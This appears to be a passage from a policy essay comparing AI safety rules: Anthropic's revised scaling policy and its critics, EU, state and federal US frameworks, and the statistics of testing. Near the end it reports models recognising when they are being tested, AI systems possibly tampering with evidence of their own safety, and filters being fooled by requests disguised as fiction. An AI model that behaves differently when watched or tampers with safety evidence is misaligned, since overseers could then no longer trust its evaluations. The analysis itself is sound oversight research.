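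Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The threshold is high because the company's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double, plausibly as a result of automation. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review.

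The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. They can publish their disagreements, including complaints about how the company treated them. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They cannot stop a release.

About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and obtained the right approvals, but a report that badly underestimated a risk could still pass.

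### The stricter rule that Anthropic wants for everyone

In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer have a duty much like the one it has given up. Once a model crosses certain thresholds, its developer should have to make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe. For example, if a model can help people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, the developer should argue convincingly that the model will not make customers, or anyone who steals its weights, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

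The standard rises with the model's abilities. For models that can automate AI research, the argument should cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and attackers backed by the most capable states. By then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so the developer should also consider whether those systems have tampered with it. Anthropic thinks that third parties should decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. National regulators could do this, which would be the strongest of the four demands set out earlier.

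Anthropic binds itself to this standard in only two cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument or loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments, it will match the protection they achieve. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing.

The policy is therefore an awkward precedent for a law that requires only reports. Anthropic holds that somebody with power over the whole industry should require companies to show that their systems are safe, and that candid reporting is what one company can usefully do in the meantime. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has said that if governments had the will to keep the risk low, he would recommend a system modelled on drug regulation, in which developers choose how to argue that their products are safe. Anyone who wants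 a legislature to require only reports needs reasons that would still hold if every company had to obey the same rule.

### Karnofsky's reasons

In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, devise policies of this kind. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for a new policy the next month. When version 3.0 appeared, he published a long defence of it, speaking for himself and not for the company.

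Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a target that was hard but possible to meet. To meet the policy's standard for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had to build filters that block dangerous requests, keep them running across all its products, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. That took cooperation from busy people all over the company, and he doubts Anthropic would have managed it without a published requirement.

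But the next level, as staff understood it, would require Anthropic to protect its model weights against hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that meeting RAND's highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible". Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

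According to Karnofsky, this put pressure on the assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy would have required it to slow down or stop while its rivals carried on. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous capability, or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, so his account is evidence of the pressure but not of a false finding. He was also defending a change he had worked for. Still, an employee has little to gain from telling the public that the company's safety assessments were under pressure.

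A law could create the same pressure, since a company that needs a favourable finding wants one no matter who imposed the rule. But a law can give the decision to someone outside the company, which Anthropic's old policy did not do.

Karnofsky's next reason is that a developer may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic adopted its stricter safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a good deal of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, and by the time a longer study in a real laboratory finishes, more powerful models are already available.

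In an invented example, a company's policy requires it to stop once it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its model would enable a catastrophe. Governments and rivals will act only if they are convinced that the chance is above 50 per cent. If the best estimate is 10 per cent and stays there, the company has to stop alone. Karnofsky once hoped that reaching a threshold would be the moment to rally other companies and governments, but he now expects that a company that stopped in this position would seem to be raising a false alarm.

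This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would persuade anybody, but a much weaker reason to release the model. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is far more than enough to justify waiting if a mistaken release would be hundreds of times worse than a mistaken delay. A regulator can also make a company and its rivals wait without first convincing the rivals.

Karnofsky also argues that one company's pause might achieve little even if people believed the warning, because some competitors are close behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic's policy similarly states that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify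 them well enough in advance to make a commitment. Of all his reasons, the one about competitors applies least well to a law, which would also bind the company's domestic rivals.

His last and most general reason is that people find it easier to write an honest report when its conclusion carries no penalty. Unlike a safety case, a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic describes catastrophic harm from one hidden and pervasive kind of misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", a claim that a company might have hesitated to publish if it needed a pass. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who criticises the new policy at length, agrees in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block a release.

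The value of that honesty depends on how people act on it. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and assessors with nothing at stake flag 18 of them, along with 8 of the safe ones. Now suppose a rule forbids releasing any flagged model, and the resulting pressure leads assessors to flag only 10 of the dangerous models and 2 of the safe ones.

| | Reports only | No release if flagged |
|---|---|---|
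| Dangerous models flagged | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 3 per cent (2 of 74) | 11 per cent (10 of 88) |
| Dangerous models that the rule itself stops | 0 | 10 |
| Safe models that the rule itself stops | 0 | 2 |

Readers learn more under the reporting rule, as Karnofsky argues. But the stricter rule keeps ten dangerous models off the market even though the pressure has badly distorted the assessments. The reporting rule prevents more harm only if companies, customers or governments respond to the 18 warnings by stopping or fixing more than ten of those models.

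Karnofsky expects some of that response to come from inside the company. He thinks staff will work hard to meet the Roadmap's goals because failure would embarrass Anthropic, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews, though he calls it an open question whether these incentives will be as strong as the threat of a pause. One early result is encouraging. Anthropic aimed to find ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It gave itself until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic both chose this goal and judged that it had met it.

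### The lost promise to pause

Williams and Freund at first worried mainly about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. They think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously.

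They answer their own objection by arguing that the promise was worth less than it seemed. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the promise had an escape clause. Using that clause would have given the company a motive to understate how much risk its own model added. They conclude that Anthropic did better to drop the promise openly than to keep one it would not follow, and they came to see the policy more favourably overall.

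In the first part of his critique, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause senselessly just because it once said it would. But he points out that a voluntary promise has force only because people get angry when a company breaks it. Karnofsky treats that anger as a reason to make fewer binding promises, which gives up the only thing that enforced them. Mowshowitz also worries that a company that no longer expects to pause may stop maintaining its ability to do so.

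The dispute became more complicated in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also delayed training (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic can evidently hold back without a standing promise to do so, but it chose when to pause and can end the pause when it likes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. In early December it was too soon to tell whether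 this pause would qualify.

One part of the objection is still unanswered. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying in the situation Mowshowitz considers most likely, where Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards.

### Self-grading, trust and imitation

Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. Mowshowitz asks who decides whether a safety argument is strong. If the company does, he expects it to find its own argument convincing whenever a release matters enough.

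Karnofsky replies that outside review is still an experiment. Few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do it, partly because many Anthropic employees share social circles with the researchers who might review their work, and could become donors to those researchers' organisations. A reviewer who had seen confidential evidence could also damage the company with an unfair verdict that it could not rebut in public. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could still have helped reviewing organisations develop by committing to work with them.

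The company has since partly addressed its critics' concerns. The trust, which can request a review, must now also approve the reviewers. Amodei reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company with access like that of employees. More outsiders will therefore see the evidence, although the policy does not let any reviewer reject a report. This weakness predates version 3.0, since Anthropic's executives also judged whether the company had made "the required showing" under version 2.2. It counts against any policy that a company enforces on itself, whether the policy requires safety or only candour.

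The complaint about broken trust is harder to answer. Mowshowitz collects statements by Anthropic employees who had presented the old policy as binding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision, and Hubinger maintains that he was only describing the conditions, without promising that they would never change. But Drake Thomas, also an Anthropic employee, thinks the company's language in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

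Thomas deserves credit for that concession, but it does not restore the trust, and a reporting rule depends on trust more than an approval rule does. A regulator with power over a release can demand more evidence from a company it doubts, but someone who only reads a published report has to rely on the company's account of tests they cannot repeat.

Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own promises, without taking on the new duty to report. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare the reports companies publish and pressure those with poor ones. He admits that nothing in the policy's text forces a report to be good. A company with little interest in safety could adopt the same wording and publish a short report with little substance twice a year.

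Legislation could prevent that by specifying what every developer must investigate. Amodei now proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, together with limits on the pace of development. His proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's further complaint that a company which blames its retreat on the lack of regulation should campaign harder for it. But officials would have to judge whether each investigation was thorough enough. If they could also delay a release until the report satisfied them, the reporting rule would become a form of approval.

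## What current AI rules and company policies require

Most rules for frontier AI now require a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Governments agree much less about what should happen when a developer's assessment finds too much risk or is inconclusive. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must find a model's risks acceptable before they release it, though they set the criteria themselves. California, New York and Illinois don't require a finding that the risks are acceptable. In Congress, the sponsors of three rival proposals disagree about whether to require such a finding and who should make it.

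### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that these models make possible. The Act does not specify how low a risk must be before a model goes on sale. In July 2025, the European Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers catastrophic risk.

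Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but it can try to persuade the Commission that it complies in other ways. The rule against releasing a model without finding its risks acceptable is in the Code, not the Act, so it binds only companies that accepted it.

Before selling a model, a company that has signed must identify the risks, write scenarios for how each could arise, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". These companies must all consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

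Under Measure 4.1, the company then compares each risk with acceptance criteria already set out in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For cyberattacks, it might put a model that helps beginners find known software flaws in tier 1, and one that can break into a defended network unaided in tier 2. It might then accept a tier 1 model if staff monitor its use, and a tier 2 model only if access is limited to vetted customers.

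The company must add a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the testers have failed to draw out its full ability, or users find ways round the safeguards. Suppose that tier 2 starts at a test score of 50 per cent, and that better prompting has raised the scores of earlier models by 15 percentage points. A new model that scores 40 per cent tests below the threshold, but a company applying the margin should treat it as a tier 2 model because better prompting could raise its score to 55 per cent.

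Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, use or sell a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead.

Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against release, because a company that cannot tell whether a risk is acceptable has not determined that it is. The Code's preamble supports this reading, since it cites the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess. The Code makes the third of the four demands set out earlier, that a developer may proceed only if its own case meets a limit. Anthropic has dropped that duty from its own policy but still has it in Europe because it signed the Code.

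Under Measure 7.2, the company must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must describe its safety margins, explain how it decided to proceed, and state whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The same measure requires the company to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, called "defeaters" in the language of safety cases. A company that relies on filters to block dangerous requests might write that its argument fails if attackers get past them in more than one attempt in a thousand. It would have to update its report if that happened, after a serious incident, or if better tests suggested that its assessment was materially wrong. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable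 models every six months in any case.

### How much the developer decides for itself

The Code does not set a level of tolerable risk. The company writes the tiers, chooses the safeguards, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Two companies with equally capable models could follow the Code and reach opposite decisions. A company could also redraw a tier as its newest model approached that tier, as long as it recorded how and why it had changed its framework.

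Some of the Code's provisions make this freedom harder to abuse. A company must explain how its criteria ensure the risks are acceptable, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art", so it cannot simply pick a convenient threshold. In a large company, the executive responsible for risk assessment must not also run research or product development. Outside evaluators must take part in testing unless the company can show an exception applies. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so an official who doubts the company's interpretation can look at some of what the model did.

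But the official may be reading about a model that is already on sale. The company doesn't have to provide its report until it releases the model. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, although it must send its justification without delay. A North Sea operator, by contrast, can't start work until the regulator accepts its safety case.

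The AI Office's influence therefore comes mainly from what it can do afterwards. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties took effect. Four months is too short a time for enough decisions to accumulate to show how strictly officials will judge what counts as acceptable.

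A company needs to make a favourable finding before it can start selling a model, but after that, officials have to find fault with the finding to stop the sale. This takes expert staff, and if officials can't read the companies' reports closely, the companies' own findings will stand by default. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the safety chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing-power threshold within a few years.

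### California, New York and Illinois

California legislators once came close to requiring more than a framework. Under the first version of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training a model. To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

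The bill's central requirement became a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August 2024, after lobbying by AI companies including Anthropic, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which courts already use as a standard in negligence cases.

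The two standards can lead to different results when evidence is inconclusive. A developer might run every known test and still be unable to tell whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would have failed the earlier standard because it has no assurance that the model is safe. It could argue that it had met the later one, since no careful developer could have learned more, though a court might reply that a careful developer would not release a model it could not assess.

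The final bill also banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The burden of proof would have fallen on the state's attorney general, who would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable. The developer would not have had to demonstrate anything to an official before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

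Wiener's next bill, SB 53, omitted both the assurance and the ban. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, and review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

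SB 53 requires a developer to investigate its model's risks and report the results, but it does not make release depend on what the investigation finds. A developer that concludes its model is dangerous may publish that conclusion and release the model on the same day. The developer also largely decides how thorough the investigation will be. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

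Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, it can be stricter for some companies than for others. Suppose one company promises in its framework to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its safeguards are adequate, while a rival promises only to test for that ability and discuss the results. If both release such a model without adequate safeguards, only the first company has broken the law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to make the first kind of promise. A company that has already made it can remove it before releasing the model, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

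New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. From 1 January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish and follow a framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

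Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It too takes effect at the start of 2027, and in 2028 it will become the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit makes what a company publishes about itself more credible, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak framework without finding that its models are safe.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way California applies its law could affect other places. New York and the sponsors of a federal bill have adopted much of the California law's wording.

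### Three proposals in Congress

Pressure for stricter federal rules grew during 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set those standards and to make independent audits mandatory. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes similar calls for independent assessment from policymakers and the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

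None of the three main proposals is law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance (2026), with Trahan among the cosponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases distributed by Targeted News Service.

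The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's wording about writing, publishing and complying with a framework, and adds two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check that it had followed its framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would also need an assessment from a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, who would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were good enough. A verifier might therefore criticise a company's framework as too weak even if an auditor had found that the company followed it fully.

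The verifier needs an acceptance criterion to make that judgement, and the July bill, unlike the state laws, provides one. The developer's safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple comparison the model would pass, even though its chance of causing a catastrophe is 100 times higher than a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow. This test therefore permits more risk for models with greater benefits, a kind of trade-off that Goemans and colleagues wanted to keep out of safety cases.

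The July bill does not specify how verifiers should measure either side of the comparison. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Commerce Department would have to find the whole plan adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems.

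The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what developers have to look for, because it covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state laws have the same restriction, but an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. If a model helped a thousand unconnected criminals steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would be large enough to count. A developer could leave such a danger out of its framework and still comply.

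*Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals. It still relies on independent verifiers. The government could block a dangerous model, but a developer would not first have to show that the model met a government standard.

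The MONITOR Act would instead require approval first, which is the strongest of the four demands. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would gather much of the evidence itself, whereas in an ordinary safety case developers choose the tests and present the results. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations and that states could adopt stronger protections.

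The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. In practice, officials could ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone finding a particular model safe or dangerous. One version would restrict inputs to AI development, such as computing power. Officials could check a cap on computing power more easily than a claim that a model has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster.

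Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The sponsors intend this power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The government would therefore need evidence of danger to stop a release during the first 18 months, and developers would have to meet a safety standard only after that.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

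Two of the largest developers have policies that go further than the state laws require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It set a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before OpenAI could release it. A model that reached "Critical" also needed them during development, and OpenAI had to halt further development until it had worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

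OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviewed reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leaders then decided, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI thus accepted a duty to show safety, and its own leadership judged whether it had met that duty.

Like Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's had an exception for competition. If a rival released a model with "High" abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

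Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a severe risk. Under the September 2025 version, once a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case for releasing it, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the release. That version extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind makes the third demand of itself.

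Google DeepMind requires a safety case only after its tests show that a model has reached a critical level. For any other model, the argument for safety rests on the tests that placed it below that level. If testers underestimate a model, nobody will write the safety case that might have exposed the danger. Google DeepMind also warned in the February 2025 version of its policy that it might follow these procedures only if other companies adopted similar ones.

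Both companies can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did. But California can enforce any commitment in the framework each company publishes under SB 53 while it remains in the framework. Both must also meet the European Code's requirement to find risks acceptable.

The table compares these rules and proposals, along with Anthropic's policy. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to the 2025 versions.

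| Rule or policy | What it demands | Who judges the risk | If the finding is unfavourable or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A finding that risks are acceptable | The developer, by its own criteria; the AI Office can challenge the finding | The developer may not proceed until it has made the risks acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | A framework, adherence to it, and published results | The developer | Release is legal unless it breaks the developer's own framework |
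| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | The developer | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer, subject to audit | Similar to SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposed) | Investigation and outside verification, without binding safety standards | Independent verifiers | Release is legal unless the government blocks it as dangerous |
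| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | The government, using independent testers | The developer may not release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | A model that fails the standards is in breach, and the Secretary can block its release |
| OpenAI | Adequate safeguards once a model reaches a threshold | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | The company holds the model back, unless it uses the exception for competition |
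| Google DeepMind | An adequate safety case once a model reaches a critical level | An internal governance body | The company holds the model back |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | An investigation and a published conclusion | Company executives | The company may usually still release the model |

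## Whether the evidence can support a finding of safety

A rule that lets a developer release a model only after showing that it is safe enough would amount to a ban if no honest assessor could reach a favourable finding. A legislature that wanted a ban could pass one openly. Whether the rule amounts to a ban depends on what tests and arguments can establish about an AI model.

### What a clean run of tests can show

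Suppose testers make n attempts to get a model to do something dangerous, and none succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent of one another and representative of what users will do. The chance that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)^n

The testers cannot conclude that p is zero, but they can rule out values that would have made a clean run very unlikely. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

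n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. To bring that bound below 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million attempts without a failure. By the same calculation, showing that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' example limit of one in ten million per year would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

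Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

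Fixing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the fix may introduce a new fault and the earlier clean runs were of a slightly different program. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time. An AI developer who retrains a model to resist a newly discovered trick has the same problem.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited support to a finding of safety. If a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A company whose last eight models caused no catastrophe could therefore claim a 90 per cent chance that the next one won't either, which is far too low when the failure would be a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with failure-free tests raises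 confidence, but not dramatically. They concluded that nobody at the time could demonstrate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

But other industries accept findings of safety that testing alone could not support, including for software that flies on aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that years of records from many copies prove some products very reliable, and that makers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate its reliability statistically in advance. These industries get the rest of their confidence from engineering practices, such as keeping designs simple and changing a trusted design a little at a time. AI developers can rely less on such practices, because a new model may differ from the last in unplanned ways, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two models are.

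### How doubt adds up

Most of a safety case is argument, and each claim in it adds some doubt. The earlier figure of about 60 per cent for ten claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, assumes that the claims are independent. If an assessor does not know how they are related, the safe course is to add up the doubts. If each of the ten claims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50 per cent, so the assessor can count on only 50 per cent confidence in the whole argument. To be sure of 95 per cent confidence in the whole, the assessor would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each claim.

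The actual figure could also be higher than 60 per cent. If all the doubt comes from a single hidden problem that would make all ten claims false, the chance that they are all true is 95 per cent.

Shared problems do more damage when a developer relies on backups. Suppose a filter and a separate monitor each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same request only 1 time in 10,000. But if a user can fool both by disguising a request as fiction, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program in the hope that one version would catch another's mistakes. The extra versions helped much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others.

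### Why AI strains the assumptions

The 3 ÷ n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. For example, testers might try a model as a chatbot, but a customer might connect it to a company's email and let it work unattended overnight. The 3,000 clean conversations would be little evidence of how it behaves there.

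People who misuse a model also choose their attempts and learn from their failures. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 random attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. That person can then repeat or publish the successful attempt, after which the safeguard may fail nearly every time. A failure rate measured on random attempts doesn't account for this.

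Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, as the cyber template's designers recognised, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and the readings connect this to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure was 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Reading the model's written reasoning would not catch every case, since Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized".

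These figures don't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Until someone measures that, a cautious assessor might set aside the affected transcripts. Removing 43 per cent of 3,000 clean tests would leave 1,710 and raise the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570. Even that bound assumes the remaining tests cover the dangerous situations, which they may not if the most dramatic scenarios are also the easiest to recognise as tests.

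### A cyber claim that expired

Until recently, a developer could have argued that no AI model could break into a well-defended company network without human help. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

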